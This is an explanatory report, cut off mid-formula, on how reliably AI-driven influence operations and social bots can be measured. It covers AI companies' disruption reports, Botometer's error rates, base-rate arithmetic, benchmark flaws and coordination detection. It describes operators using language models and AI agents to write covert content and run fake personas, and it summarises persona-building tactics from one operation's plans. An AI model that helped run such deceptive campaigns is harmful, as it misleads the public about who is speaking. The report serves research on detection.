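# How reliably AI-driven influence operations on social platforms can be measured

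## What an influence operation is and what would have to be measured

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public debate or decisions that hides who is behind it. Governments run them, as do political parties, advertising agencies and firms that sell the service. On social platforms, these operations usually use accounts that pose as ordinary citizens or local newspapers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, similarly defines them as attempts to manipulate opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024).

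An operation can post only accurate news and still meet that definition, because the deception concerns who is speaking. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, applies the same principle in its policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), its term for networks of accounts, pages and groups that work together under false identities to mislead people. According to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the company removes these networks for that behaviour, whatever they post. Anonymity alone does not meet the definition. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) points out that people under totalitarian regimes may have good reason to conceal themselves, and treats concealment as covert misrepresentation only when the anonymous person pretends to be somebody else.

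### From the operator to the audience

An influence operation has an operator, accounts, posts and, if it succeeds, an audience. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces one campaign, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", from operator to audience. The operator was probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial government clients. It used a set of X accounts to pose as Americans of various backgrounds. The posts were short comments and comic strips about AI data centres pushing up household electricity bills, alongside links to genuine news stories about the power market. OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity.

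The team also gave ChatGPT its internal work reports to edit, so OpenAI could read the team's plans. One report, about Facebook, recommended four tactics that people can carry out by hand: building personas with believable daily lives, having the accounts interact so that support looked spontaneous, combining ordinary posts with paid advertisements, and keeping backup accounts.

Influence operations can use AI in several ways. In the data-centre case, ChatGPT wrote comments and added text to images, and the team asked it for code to log in to several platforms automatically. Models can also generate fake people. Meta removed a Russian network that had invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", whose analysts existed only in matching AI-generated photos and videos. Models can also run all or many of an operation's accounts. Meta found a commercial operation in Israel that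 had connected clusters of fake accounts to an AI service, which mass-produced relevant comments to increase engagement on the operation's main pages.

US officials told The New York Times that Chinese, Iranian and Israeli groups had used AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks without constant prompting, for every stage of an influence operation, from opening accounts to coordinating the message (summarised in The Jerusalem Post, 2026). IntelEye, one of the firms named in the investigation, acknowledged that it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents. It said that about 1,000 of the accounts worked and called the exercise defensive research.

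An AI-driven influence operation is one in which AI models write the content, run the accounts, or both, and it matters which. Meta identified some use of generative AI in every coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) network in its August 2026 report. But that finding covers both networks with a few synthetic profile photos and networks whose production was fully automated, so it doesn't show how much of the work the models did.

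### Seven questions that reports run together

Analysts have been splitting the subject up for years. François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, observed that the American public argued mostly about actors (who is a Russian troll?), technology companies about behaviour and governments about content. Pamment, in *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework*, added degree and effect. For measurement even that is too coarse, since "behaviour" covers automation, coordination and deception, and a method that detects one of them can be useless for the others. At least seven questions need separate answers:

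1. Is the account automated? A bot is an account that software controls wholly or partly, whether or not it deceives anyone.
2. Do the accounts act together, or do they merely resemble each other?
3. Do they deceive? An inauthentic account misrepresents who runs it, whether a person or software does the running.
4. Does AI do the work, and which part of it?
5. Who directs the campaign? An attribution is a claim about who operates, pays for or directs it.
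6. Who saw it? Reach is the number of real people outside the operation who saw its content.
7. Did it change anyone? The persuasive effect is the change in belief or behaviour compared with what would have happened without exposure.

Automation, coordination, deception and AI-written text are separate properties, and a group of accounts can have one without the others. For example, a national weather service could use software to post storm warnings from fifty regional accounts in the same second. A bot count would include these accounts, which act together but deceive nobody. It would miss forty clerks in an office who type political comments all day under invented names, because they coordinate and deceive without using bots or a language model.

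Real cases can also meet some of the listed criteria without meeting others, usually the later ones. OpenAI found accounts on X that spread a false story about stolen ChatGPT data and kept interacting with accounts from a second Chinese operation, which did use ChatGPT. The accounts looked fake and coordinated, but none appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. They may have used another company's models, in which case OpenAI would have no record of it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives seem to have controlled through a made-up identity. The operatives used ChatGPT for several tasks, including faking leaked documents. The local staff apparently had no idea whom they worked for, and much of what the centre published was their own research, done in good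 faith. A text detector that correctly labelled those articles as human work would have missed the operation.

Attribution and reach also have to be measured separately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of about 70 fabricated news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts on X. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced the network to an advertising agency in France. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, using Claude to write them or to rewrite real journalism. The investigators could not confirm which customers had commissioned the material, and most of what they identified drew little observable engagement.

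In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, which broadcast it daily on FM. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Four of the Breakout Scale, Ben Nimmo's six-category scale of how far an operation has spread beyond its starting point. People presumably heard the programmes, but the scale doesn't measure whether any listener now thinks differently about France or Russia.

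Very little research has addressed the last question. In *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Nine claimed to measure an impact, all with one-off laboratory studies on narrow topics. Some of those only tested whether people could tell AI content from human content, which does not measure persuasion. Lai and colleagues argue that measuring a change in the world requires a reliable way to detect the AI content, a baseline from before it arrived, and a way to account for everything else that was happening. For influence operations, the baseline is mostly missing because existing work consists largely of separate case studies that nobody has put into a common form.

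### Who does the measuring

The answers come from platforms, AI companies, academics, commercial firms and governments, and each of them sees a different stretch of the chain.

| Who measures | What they see | What they mostly miss | What they have at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | IP addresses, logins, devices and links among accounts on their own service | Other platforms, the planning, often the paying client | A reputation for keeping the service clean |
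| AI companies | Prompts, drafts, code and plans that users upload | What happens after posting; work done with other models | Showing that they catch misuse of their own product |
| Academics and other independent researchers | Public posts across platforms; data that platforms choose to release | Logins, devices, phone numbers | Funding, publication, continued access to data |
| Commercial detection firms | Public posts; whatever clients supply | The platforms' internal signals | Sales, which grow with the threat |
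| Governments | Intelligence and evidence from legal cases | Platform and AI company data, unless they request or compel it | Foreign policy and domestic politics |

The platforms' technical signals are the strongest evidence available for the first three questions, but they don't answer the rest. DiResta, who spent years analysing such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the signals might convince Twitter that a network operated from China without establishing who ran it, whether the Chinese government directed it or whether it accomplished anything. An AI company such as Anthropic may see an operation earlier, while its operators are still choosing targets and drafting posts, but loses sight of it once it goes live. Both companies and researchers can also miss operations that use models anyone can download. IntelEye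 built its agents on one such model, DeepSeek, and an operator who runs it on their own machines sends no prompts to any company.

The interests in the last column affect what gets published. OpenAI has a direct stake in American data centres, so its report on covert criticism of data centres concerns criticism of its own business. In August 2026, X announced that it had found some 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about AI and energy policy. DiResta objected that politicians were conflating the two numbers and that neither X nor OpenAI was disinterested. She also has a stake, because she helped run an election research project that became a political target.

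Commercial firms have the most obvious motive because they sell protection. *The Language of Disinformation*, a marketing page from the detection company Cyabra, warns businesses that "everyone's fair game". Sometimes a company that claims to offer protection runs an operation itself. Anthropic describes an Istanbul company's platform that posed as a counter-disinformation tool and managed about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian politics. Governments that oppose influence operations can also be linked to them. The Stanford group studied networks linked to Russia, China and Iran, as well as covert campaigns by contractors with links to the Pentagon.

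The findings can still be true despite this, but a finding is more credible when organizations that can see different parts of an operation contribute to it. Meta found the Burke Institute network after OpenAI passed on information. OpenAI could see how its models were used, and Meta could see the accounts and about $6,400 in ad spending.

### How often a detector is wrong

For the first four questions, investigators often rely on a detector, meaning any method that classifies accounts or posts by whether they are the kind being sought. To measure how good a detector is, they need ground truth, meaning labels they know to be right from evidence independent of the detector. They can then calculate recall, the share of real cases that the detector finds, and the false positive rate, the share of genuine accounts that it wrongly flags.

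A reader of the results usually wants a different number, precision, which is the share of flagged accounts that really are what the method says. Precision depends on the two rates and also on prevalence, the true share of such accounts in the population:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

On a hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 accounts, 1% belong to an operation. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would find 9,000 of the 10,000 accounts in the operation, but it would also flag 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine accounts. About 85% of the 58,500 accounts it flags would therefore be genuine.

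Precision is low because genuine accounts are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces far more false positives than correct detections. If only 0.1% of accounts belonged to the operation, precision would fall below 2%. In a laboratory test on a sample that was half operation and half genuine, the same detector would have a precision of about 95%, and someone could quote that figure in good faith. To reach 90% precision on the original platform with the same recall, the false positive rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.1%.

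False positives also distort estimates of how common fake accounts are. The detector flagged 5.85% of accounts on a platform where 1% were fake, and it would flag 5% on a platform where none were. Analysts can correct for this if they know both error rates well, but measuring those rates requires good ground truth, which is scarce. Analysts often use a list of accounts that a platform has already removed instead. That list includes only operations the platform caught, so a detector can have high recall against it and still miss every operation that was better hidden.

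An accurate count is no use if it counts the wrong thing, so a score also needs construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is named after. In 2022 Twitter reported that fewer than 5% of its accounts were fakes or spammers. Elon Musk, who was trying to buy the company, disputed the figure, and people argued about it as a question of "bots". Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, from the team that made the bot detector Botometer, objected in Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022) that fake accounts, spammers and bots are different things. A human may run a fake account, and a bot may deliver disaster alerts. A "bot score" that mostly tracked how often an account posts would do badly on both. But if the people who labelled the test accounts had also gone by posting frequency, its measured precision and recall would look excellent.

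## Bots: how classifiers score accounts and how often they are wrong

Many of the best-known figures for bots on Twitter come from one tool, Botometer, which Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media launched in 2014. Researchers used it to estimate that bots posted 19% of the tweets about the 2016 US presidential election and made up 9.9% of the followers of German political parties in 2017. Botometer is designed to detect automation, so even a perfect version would not detect deception. When other researchers closely examined samples of the accounts it had flagged, they found that nearly all the accounts belonged to people.

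### From labelled accounts to a score

Botometer is a supervised classifier, meaning it learns to tell bots from humans by finding patterns in accounts that somebody has already labelled. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, three of its developers, explain its fourth version in *Botometer 101* (2022).

The labels came from 14 datasets. In some, people had inspected and labeled each account. In others, researchers had labeled accounts by where they found them, counting followers bought from vendors as bots and celebrities as humans. Yang and colleagues concede that such labels are only a proxy for ground truth. The field has no agreed working definition of a social bot, and even experienced researchers can't classify some accounts that mix human and automated posting.

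To score an account, Botometer collected the account's 200 most recent tweets and the tweets that mentioned it, then converted them into more than 1,000 numbers, called features. These covered the account's profile (such as the length of the screen name), its friends and network, and the timing, language and sentiment of its posts. A model called a random forest then applied a large set of rules to the features, and each rule voted for "bot" or "human". The fourth version used several of these forests, one for each type of bot in the training data and one for humans, and combined their results into a score between 0 and 1. Because the language and sentiment features worked only in English, Botometer also gave a "universal" score that left them out.

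An account with a score of 0.7 looks more like the bots in the training data than an account with a score of 0.3 does, but the score does not mean there is a 70% chance that the account is a bot. Botometer also offered a probability, called the "complete automation probability", which adds an assumption about how common bots are. Yang and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.96 with a probability of 90%, which means that 90% of all accounts scoring 0.96 or more are bots.

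They then mistakenly call the other 10% "a false positive rate of 10%". It is one minus the precision, which can be very far from the false positive rate. On a platform with a million accounts, of which 15% are bots, suppose a threshold flags 10,000 accounts and 1,000 of them are human. The precision is 90%, but the false positive rate is 1,000 out of 850,000, or about 0.12%. Anyone who used 10% as the false positive rate in a formula would overstate that rate by a factor of about 85.

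Botometer gives each account a score, and researchers choose the threshold above which they count an account as a bot. Their thresholds have differed widely. The Pew Research Center used 0.43 in a 2018 study of tweets that linked to popular websites, while Keller and Klinger, who produced the German figure, used 0.76. Botometer's developers advised on their website against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot.

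Some studies still use a score cutoff to label accounts as bots, despite the advice against it. *The Niche Connectivity Paradox* (2025), a study of vaccine hesitancy, labels every account above 0.5 a bot because the scores in its data split into two groups at about that point. But Yang and colleagues report that the fourth version of the tool tends to produce two clusters of scores in any case, so the split may reflect the model more than the accounts. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how Twitter users respond to fake news, uses the scores more carefully. It inspects all 272 accounts that scored above 0.4, then keeps them in the sample because the tool is known to produce false positives.

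Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, argue that choosing a threshold makes the usual way of estimating prevalence circular. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible should call an account a bot when

prevalence × probability of these features in a bot > (1 − prevalence) × probability of these features in a human

The right threshold therefore depends on the prevalence of bots, which is what the researcher is trying to measure. Someone who expects many bots will set a low threshold and find many. The complete automation probability has the same weakness because it assumes that 15% of accounts are bots. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, that figure came from running an earlier version of Botometer without checking the results by hand.

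Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring recall and the false positive rate at their chosen threshold, on accounts like those in the study, and using both rates to correct the bot count. This works at any threshold, but few of the researchers who used Botometer did it.

### Testing the scores on obvious cases

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer's third version on 4,134 accounts. They used five datasets, and they chose the first four because a person could easily tell the bots from the humans:

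- 516 members of the German parliament
- 502 members of the US Congress
- 928 bots, most of which openly described themselves as bots
- 27 German-language bots
- 2,161 accounts, both bots and humans, from Botometer's own training data

For three months in 2019, a script requested a score for every account every day.

Across all the accounts, Botometer achieved an AUC of 0.85. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Botometer's developers had reported 0.94 on their own data. The tool came close to that when separating the US politicians from the bots (0.93) but did much worse with the German politicians (0.77).

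An AUC doesn't reflect how rare bots are, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled their data to simulate a Twitter where 15% of accounts were bots. At Keller and Klinger's seemingly strict threshold of 0.76, 41% of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. When the human accounts were German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 90% of the bots.

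These results imply low false positive rates, about 2.5% for the full set and 5.6% for the German one. Precision was still poor because humans far outnumbered bots. The assumed 15% share of bots is also probably too high. If only 5% of accounts were bots, about 70% of the flagged accounts would be human at the same error rates, even in the full set.

The scores also changed over time. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another, as did 7.4% of the German politicians but only 0.6% of the American ones. A study that collects its scores on a single day would classify some accounts differently if it collected them a week later.

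Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians might really have used automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser rechecked the 27 politicians whom the tool had wrongly flagged and found one possible case, a politician whose Facebook posts were also posted automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that the fourth version performed better overall. Its improvement on accounts of this kind is hard to measure, because its training data include a set of politicians and bots named "kaiser", apparently these same test accounts. A model's accuracy on accounts it was trained on is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. The same overlap may have affected Botometer's results for Congress. Gallwitz and Kreil found that it flagged 47% of the members who were on Twitter in April 2018 but 0.4% in May 2019, and they suspect that its makers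 had added the members to the training data in the meantime.

### Looking at the accounts that studies called bots

Politicians and self-declared bots are not representative of users and bots in general, so Gallwitz and Kreil examined the accounts that Botometer flagged in actual research. Researchers were reluctant to share their lists of bots, and only one team, Dunn and colleagues, provided the raw data from a peer-reviewed study.

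Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the original German analysis in May 2019. They found 521,991 followers of the seven parties who had tweeted at least once, and Botometer scored 270,572 of them above 0.76. The share of bots appeared to have risen from 9.9% to 51.8% in the 20 months since the 2017 federal election. Gallwitz and Kreil then sorted the flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th and studied in detail what the resulting 109 accounts tweeted, when they tweeted, which apps they used and whom they talked to.

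They judged that none of the 109 was a bot. More than a fifth had posted only one tweet, and Botometer gave almost any such account a very high score. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never received an answer. Others had posted nothing for months or years.

In a study of vaccine-critical tweets, Dunn and colleagues scored about 5.1 million accounts that had tweeted about vaccines and flagged 197,971 as bots, using a threshold of 0.5. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled every 1,500th flagged account and checked the 121 of those 132 accounts that still existed. They judged that 116 were run by hand. Many of these belonged to people who used their real names and worked in medicine, including a paediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five used some automation, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs,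 but none of them spread vaccine-critical material. Dunn and colleagues had concluded that bots played only a limited part in spreading such material, and the hand check strengthens that conclusion.

Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two studies of the pandemic whose authors had checked their own results.

| Accounts studied | Flagged accounts checked by hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
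| Accounts tweeting about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 |
| Accounts in the debate about masks | 29 | 0 |
| Accounts taking a position on Covid vaccines | 68 | 1 |

Together that is 6 automated accounts out of 327, a precision of about 2%.

Finding no bots among 109 sampled accounts is compatible with a true share of up to about 2.7%, or some 7,300 bots among the flagged followers. Gallwitz and Kreil's best guess of zero is reasonable but uncertain. The 11 deleted accounts add uncertainty to the vaccine study, since one would expect bots to be deleted. If all 11 were bots, the precision in that study would rise from 4% to 12%.

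*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) responds to Gallwitz and Kreil. Yang and Menczer, who co-wrote it, also helped make Botometer. The paper objects that Gallwitz and Kreil changed their criteria along the way, treated suspended accounts inconsistently and used a narrower definition of a bot than Botometer does. If partial automation is enough to make an account a bot, a tool is right to flag an account that automatically reposts from another service.

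That is a fair point about definitions, but few of the flagged accounts would count as bots even under a broader one. Among the 109 party followers, Gallwitz and Kreil describe a local party branch that cross-posted from Facebook and Instagram, a user who had posted a few Instagram links and six people who had sent a tweet through the mobile game 8 Ball Pool. Counting all eight as bots would raise the precision from zero to about 7%, but the headline "bots follow German parties" would then refer partly to people who play a mobile game.

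Cresci and colleagues also criticize Gallwitz and Kreil for testing Botometer on public figures, whose accounts are often run by a social media team. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer had already complained that critics picked small sets of accounts with high error rates. Both criticisms apply to the tests on members of Congress, Nobel laureates and journalists, but not to the samples of 109 and 121 accounts, which Gallwitz and Kreil took at fixed intervals from all the accounts Botometer had flagged.

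Comparing the party followers with Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test shows that Botometer's false positive rate depends on who is in the sample, which neither study spells out. If practically all of the flagged followers were human, the rate among them was about 52%. In the same spring and at the same threshold, it was about 5.6% among German members of parliament. Among accounts that tweeted about vaccines, it was under 4%, even at the looser threshold of 0.5, because people who have just tweeted about a topic are active. Dormant accounts alone can raise the rate about tenfold, so researchers can't assume that a rate measured in one study applies to another.

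### Why benchmark results looked so good

The fourth version of Botometer had an AUC of 0.99 on its own labelled data, and reported figures for rival detectors on public benchmark datasets are similar. A team at MIT wanted to filter out bots before studying harmful information, and an off-the-shelf model immediately reached 99% accuracy. Zachary Schutzman, one of the team, said "We assumed we'd done something wrong" when he spoke to Walsh for *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems*.

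Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, trained decision trees on 11 widely used benchmarks. Each tree classifies an account after at most four yes-or-no questions. On most of the benchmarks with published results, the trees' accuracy was within five percentage points of the best published model's.

The models had learned how each dataset was put together. On a popular dataset called cresci-2017, asking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy, because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters. On a dataset from 2020, it was enough to ask whether Twitter had verified the account, because the builders had started from well-known users and had automatically labelled verified accounts as human. On a third, most of the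 separation came from the date the account was opened, because the researchers had collected spam accounts during one eight-month period.

If that is so, a model trained on one dataset should fail on another, and Hays and colleagues found that it usually does. They trained a random forest on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that a model classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. In six of ten such tests, the balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.57. It was 0.77 or more in three others, where the left-out dataset shared accounts with the training data or came from the same research group.

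Botometer's ensemble is based on the idea that bots fall into a few types, so a model trained on some fake followers will recognise others. Hays and colleagues also tested this idea and found that simple rules could identify which dataset a bot had come from, even when all the bots were supposedly of the same type. A specialised model may therefore learn the quirks of one batch of fake followers and fail to recognise the next.

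Labels that people assign by hand may also be biased. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that annotators are more likely to call an account a bot when they disagree with its opinions. A detector trained on such labels could reproduce the bias, and testing it against the same labels would not reveal the problem.

Cresci and colleagues call the comparison unfair because it sets a trivial classifier built for one dataset against a general-purpose tool. This objection partly misses the point, since Hays and colleagues built their trees to expose problems in the data and say the trees would make poor detectors. A stronger objection is that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised methods that judge one account at a time. Their cross-dataset test also relied mainly on four numbers, such as an account's follower count, and they never ran Botometer itself, which uses a thousand features. Their result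 shows that the benchmarks can't support a claim of 99% accuracy, but it doesn't establish how accurate any particular tool is in use. It also doesn't cover methods that look for groups of accounts acting together.

Cresci and colleagues also argue that nobody could build the unbiased dataset that the critics seem to want. One operator creates and runs all the bots in a network, so they resemble each other, and any sample of them will have quirks. A representative sample would have to include the networks that nobody has found yet. This is a good defence of the people who built the datasets, but it also means that nobody can use such datasets to measure detectors' recall against undiscovered bots. The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests, since Cresci and colleagues themselves write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem".

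### After Twitter closed its data

Botometer depended on free access to Twitter's data. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analyses the tool's logs, which record about 251 million queries on 99 million accounts between September 2020 and June 2023. Members of the public were still running around 520 checks a day in June 2023, but none by early July, after Twitter had tightened access.

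The tool came back in 2024 as Botometer X, an archive. According to the notes to *Botometer X Python API*, published by OSoMe, the Indiana observatory, its scores were calculated from data collected before June 2023. It uses BotometerLite, a simpler model that looks only at profile information. Anyone who looks up an account today therefore gets a score for its profile as it was before that date, and accounts opened since then have no score. Users can have new scores calculated if they supply the data themselves, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* entry, but the data is now hard to get.

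No tool has replaced Botometer as the standard. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, notes that work on Twitter now has to rely on old datasets, so nobody outside the company can reliably verify how well a detector performs on the platform today. According to Elmas, research has moved instead to bots on messaging services, networks of accounts on video platforms, and changes in an account's behaviour over its lifetime. One proposal from 2026 relies on an account's history, on the grounds that a history is harder to fake than a post, though an operator can still buy an account that already has one.

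Most benchmarks also make the task too easy, because their human accounts look nothing like bots. A better test would use genuine accounts that a detector is likely to mistake for bots. One small dataset comes close, with 519 accounts that Botometer's users had reported as misclassified, 380 of them human. The best published model that Hays and colleagues could find reached about 81% accuracy on it, compared with 73% for labeling every account human.

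Elmas's logs may contain more such cases. Botometer let people label an account after seeing its score, and of the 5,710 responses, 3,528 were "human", 1,285 were "bot" and 897 were "cyborg", a mixture of the two. These labels are biased because people who disagree with a score are the most likely to respond, and many were labelling their own accounts. But the accounts are the kind that people suspect in practice. Unlike those in a benchmark full of new spam accounts, the typical account that the public checked was almost four years old and had posted thousands of tweets. Only 4.4% of the accounts checked were 30 days old or younger.

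Accounts run by language models make old test results even less useful. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research published up to 2024. In some controlled tests, detectors were more than 98% accurate, while in others as many as 29.6% of bots enhanced with language models escaped detection. These figures come from different experiments, so they don't conflict, and neither predicts how well a detector would work on a live platform. The language models in these tests are also at least two years old.

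Good training examples of these accounts are hard to collect. Researchers report in Stuff (2026) that they found fox8, a network of more than a thousand bots that promoted crypto scams, because its operators had left ChatGPT's refusal messages in the posts. A detector trained on such examples would mostly learn to catch careless operators.

Gallwitz and Kreil wrote in 2022 that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. That is now out of date. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, the US Justice Department in July 2024 disrupted a Russian network of AI-generated personas that had posed as Americans on X. But Gallwitz and Kreil's criticism of the percentages doesn't depend on that claim, because most of the accounts a detector flags can belong to real people even if malicious bots exist.

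### From the flagged share to the true share

A detector's count mixes real bots with genuine accounts flagged by mistake:

flagged share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of bots and flags 12% of all accounts. If its false positive rate (the share of human accounts it wrongly flags) is 5%, the true share of bots is (12 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 9.3%. If the rate is 8%, the true share falls to 5.6%. If it is 12%, the true share is zero, because false positives alone would account for every flag. If the rate is 1%, the true share is 13.9%, higher than the flagged share, because the bots the detector misses outnumber the people it wrongly flags. A report of "12% bots" without error rates is compatible with all four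 of these true shares.

The correction works only if the error rates are right for the accounts being measured. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's German test, which used the same threshold as Keller and Klinger, implies 10% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate. Correcting Keller and Klinger's 9.9% with those rates gives about 98%, which would make nearly every follower of a German party a bot. Gallwitz and Kreil checked similar followers by hand, and their results suggest a share near zero.

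The formula is unreliable here because it divides by the difference between recall and the false positive rate, which is only 4.4 percentage points. An error of one point in the flagged share therefore changes the result by about 23 points. The false positive rate was also wrong for this population, since it came from politicians who tweet and the followers included many people who don't.

Labelling a random sample of accounts by hand can be better than using a classifier. In the study of the debate about masks, researchers labelled 500 randomly chosen accounts and found no bots, whereas Botometer had flagged 5.8% of the same accounts. If the researchers could recognise bots reliably, the true share was very probably below 0.6%. That is a big assumption, and it gets harder to satisfy as language models improve. But careful labelling of a random sample gives an estimate with a known margin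 of error, and it needs only a few hundred accounts.

### Twitter's 5% and the dispute with Musk

The estimate Musk disputed in 2022 was that fake or spam accounts made up under 5% of Twitter's "monetizable" daily users. It covered only users Twitter could show advertisements to. Hays and colleagues and Walsh, who study the subject, both describe the figure as a share of bots or automated accounts rather than of fake and spam accounts.

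Suppose both sides had meant bots and had used Botometer to settle the dispute. With the error rates from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's full set, it would flag about 3.4% of accounts if 5% were bots, and about 5.1% if 15% were. The flagged share would differ by less than two percentage points whether Twitter was right or off by a factor of three. A slightly different mix of dormant and active accounts in the sample would change it more.

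The choice of accounts would also matter. Outsiders usually start from a sample of tweets, and Elmas points out that such a sample over-represents accounts that tweet a lot. Twitter's figure covered people who used the service on a given day, many of whom only read. So bots could make up a large share of the sampled accounts but a small share of daily users.

Twitter had evidence that outsiders lacked, including logins and IP addresses, so its error rates should have been much lower. But they were not zero, and Hays and colleagues note that platforms keep their detection methods secret and may have an incentive to misrepresent how common bots are. If Twitter's method wrongly flagged 1% of genuine accounts and missed half of the fake ones, a measured share of 5% would correspond to a true share of about 8%. If it missed only a tenth of the fake ones, the true share would be about 4.5%, and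 outsiders could not tell which figure was closer.

Elmas found that the dispute set off the sharpest burst of bot-checking in the Botometer logs. The burst shows when people were worried about bots, but it isn't evidence that the number of bots rose.

### Percentages in the news

Commercial monitoring firms often publish a bot percentage within days of a public row. After the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel changed its logo in August 2025, for example, firms attributed a large part of the outrage on X to bots. The correction formula is a quick way to test such a claim, but it requires a false positive rate and a recall measured on accounts that were arguing about the same thing. Without them, the percentage is only the share flagged as bots. In the case of the German party followers, the flagged share was 52%, and almost all of those flagged could have been people.

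A detector that reacts to heavy posting also works poorly during news events, because angry people post a lot, repeat slogans and repost each other. In the study of the mask debate, the researchers examined the accounts Botometer had flagged and concluded that many were just hyperactive tweeters.

The problem gets worse when a firm counts posts instead of accounts. Suppose 1,000 people and no bots post about a boycott, and a detector wrongly flags 50 of the people, a false positive rate of 5%. It flags them because they post 20 times each while everyone else posts once, so they write 1,000 of the 1,950 posts. The firm could report that bots wrote 51% of the posts. To rule out this error, a reader would need to know how many accounts the firm flagged and what a person found when checking a random sample of them.

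Some published percentages are ones that readers can't trace to any detector. In 2026 The Regulatory Review reported that a study in the journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* had found that bot-driven amplification makes up roughly 25 percent of Twitter activity. *AI-driven disinformation* (Romanishyn, Malytska and Goncharuk, 2025), the study in question, is a policy review, written by members of a think tank in Kyiv, that draws on case studies and other people's statistics. It gives the figure in a table of trends, as "~25% of Twitter activity was bot-driven", without a citation.

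Romanishyn and colleagues discuss the table by describing the figure first as an estimate for social media interactions "in some domains" and, a sentence later, as a quarter of Twitter content. They support it with data showing that nearly half of all web traffic is non-human. But web traffic consists of requests to websites, including those from the crawlers that search engines use to index pages, so its non-human share doesn't measure how much Twitter content bots post.

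Some other bot figures in the review can be traced to a source. For example, the estimate that bots posted 19% of tweets about the 2016 election came from Botometer. The 25% figure is harder to assess because the table doesn't give the detector, threshold or sample of accounts behind it.

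## Coordination: how networks of accounts are found and what else looks the same

Botometer and similar tools score accounts one at a time, so they can miss a group whose members each look ordinary. A single username change is unremarkable, but in March 2017 researchers saw 23 Twitter accounts take the same username within five days, which is hard to explain unless somebody organised it.

Accounts coordinate when they act together by arrangement, whether one operator runs them or their owners have agreed on a plan. If a trade union asks its members to post a petition at noon, they coordinate without software or deception. People who react to the same news at noon are not coordinating, though their posts may look just as similar.

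Outsiders can't see the arrangement in public posts, so they can only measure how alike the accounts behave and infer coordination when the likeness seems too great for coincidence. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), who reported the username case, set out what became the standard method. They assume that genuine users are somewhat independent of each other and count "a surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination.

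### From shared links to clusters

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a trace that might give the group away, such as links, hashtags, images, usernames or posting times.
2. Record which account left which trace and how often, giving rare traces more weight.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Drop the weakly similar pairs and group the accounts that remain connected.

Some traces are so unusual that the researcher hardly needs the last two steps. Pacheco and colleagues linked 7,879 accounts that had shared usernames with one another. One cluster of six accounts took turns using seven names, including both @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to raise money from both sides. Links and hashtags are harder to interpret because unconnected people often share the same ones.

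A small example shows how much depends on the researcher's choices. Suppose 1,000 accounts post about a strike. Four of them, A, B, C and D, all share a news report that 500 accounts shared. A and C also share a petition that 50 accounts shared, and A and B share an obscure blog post that only five accounts shared. A common formula, which Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) use in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, gives each link this weight:

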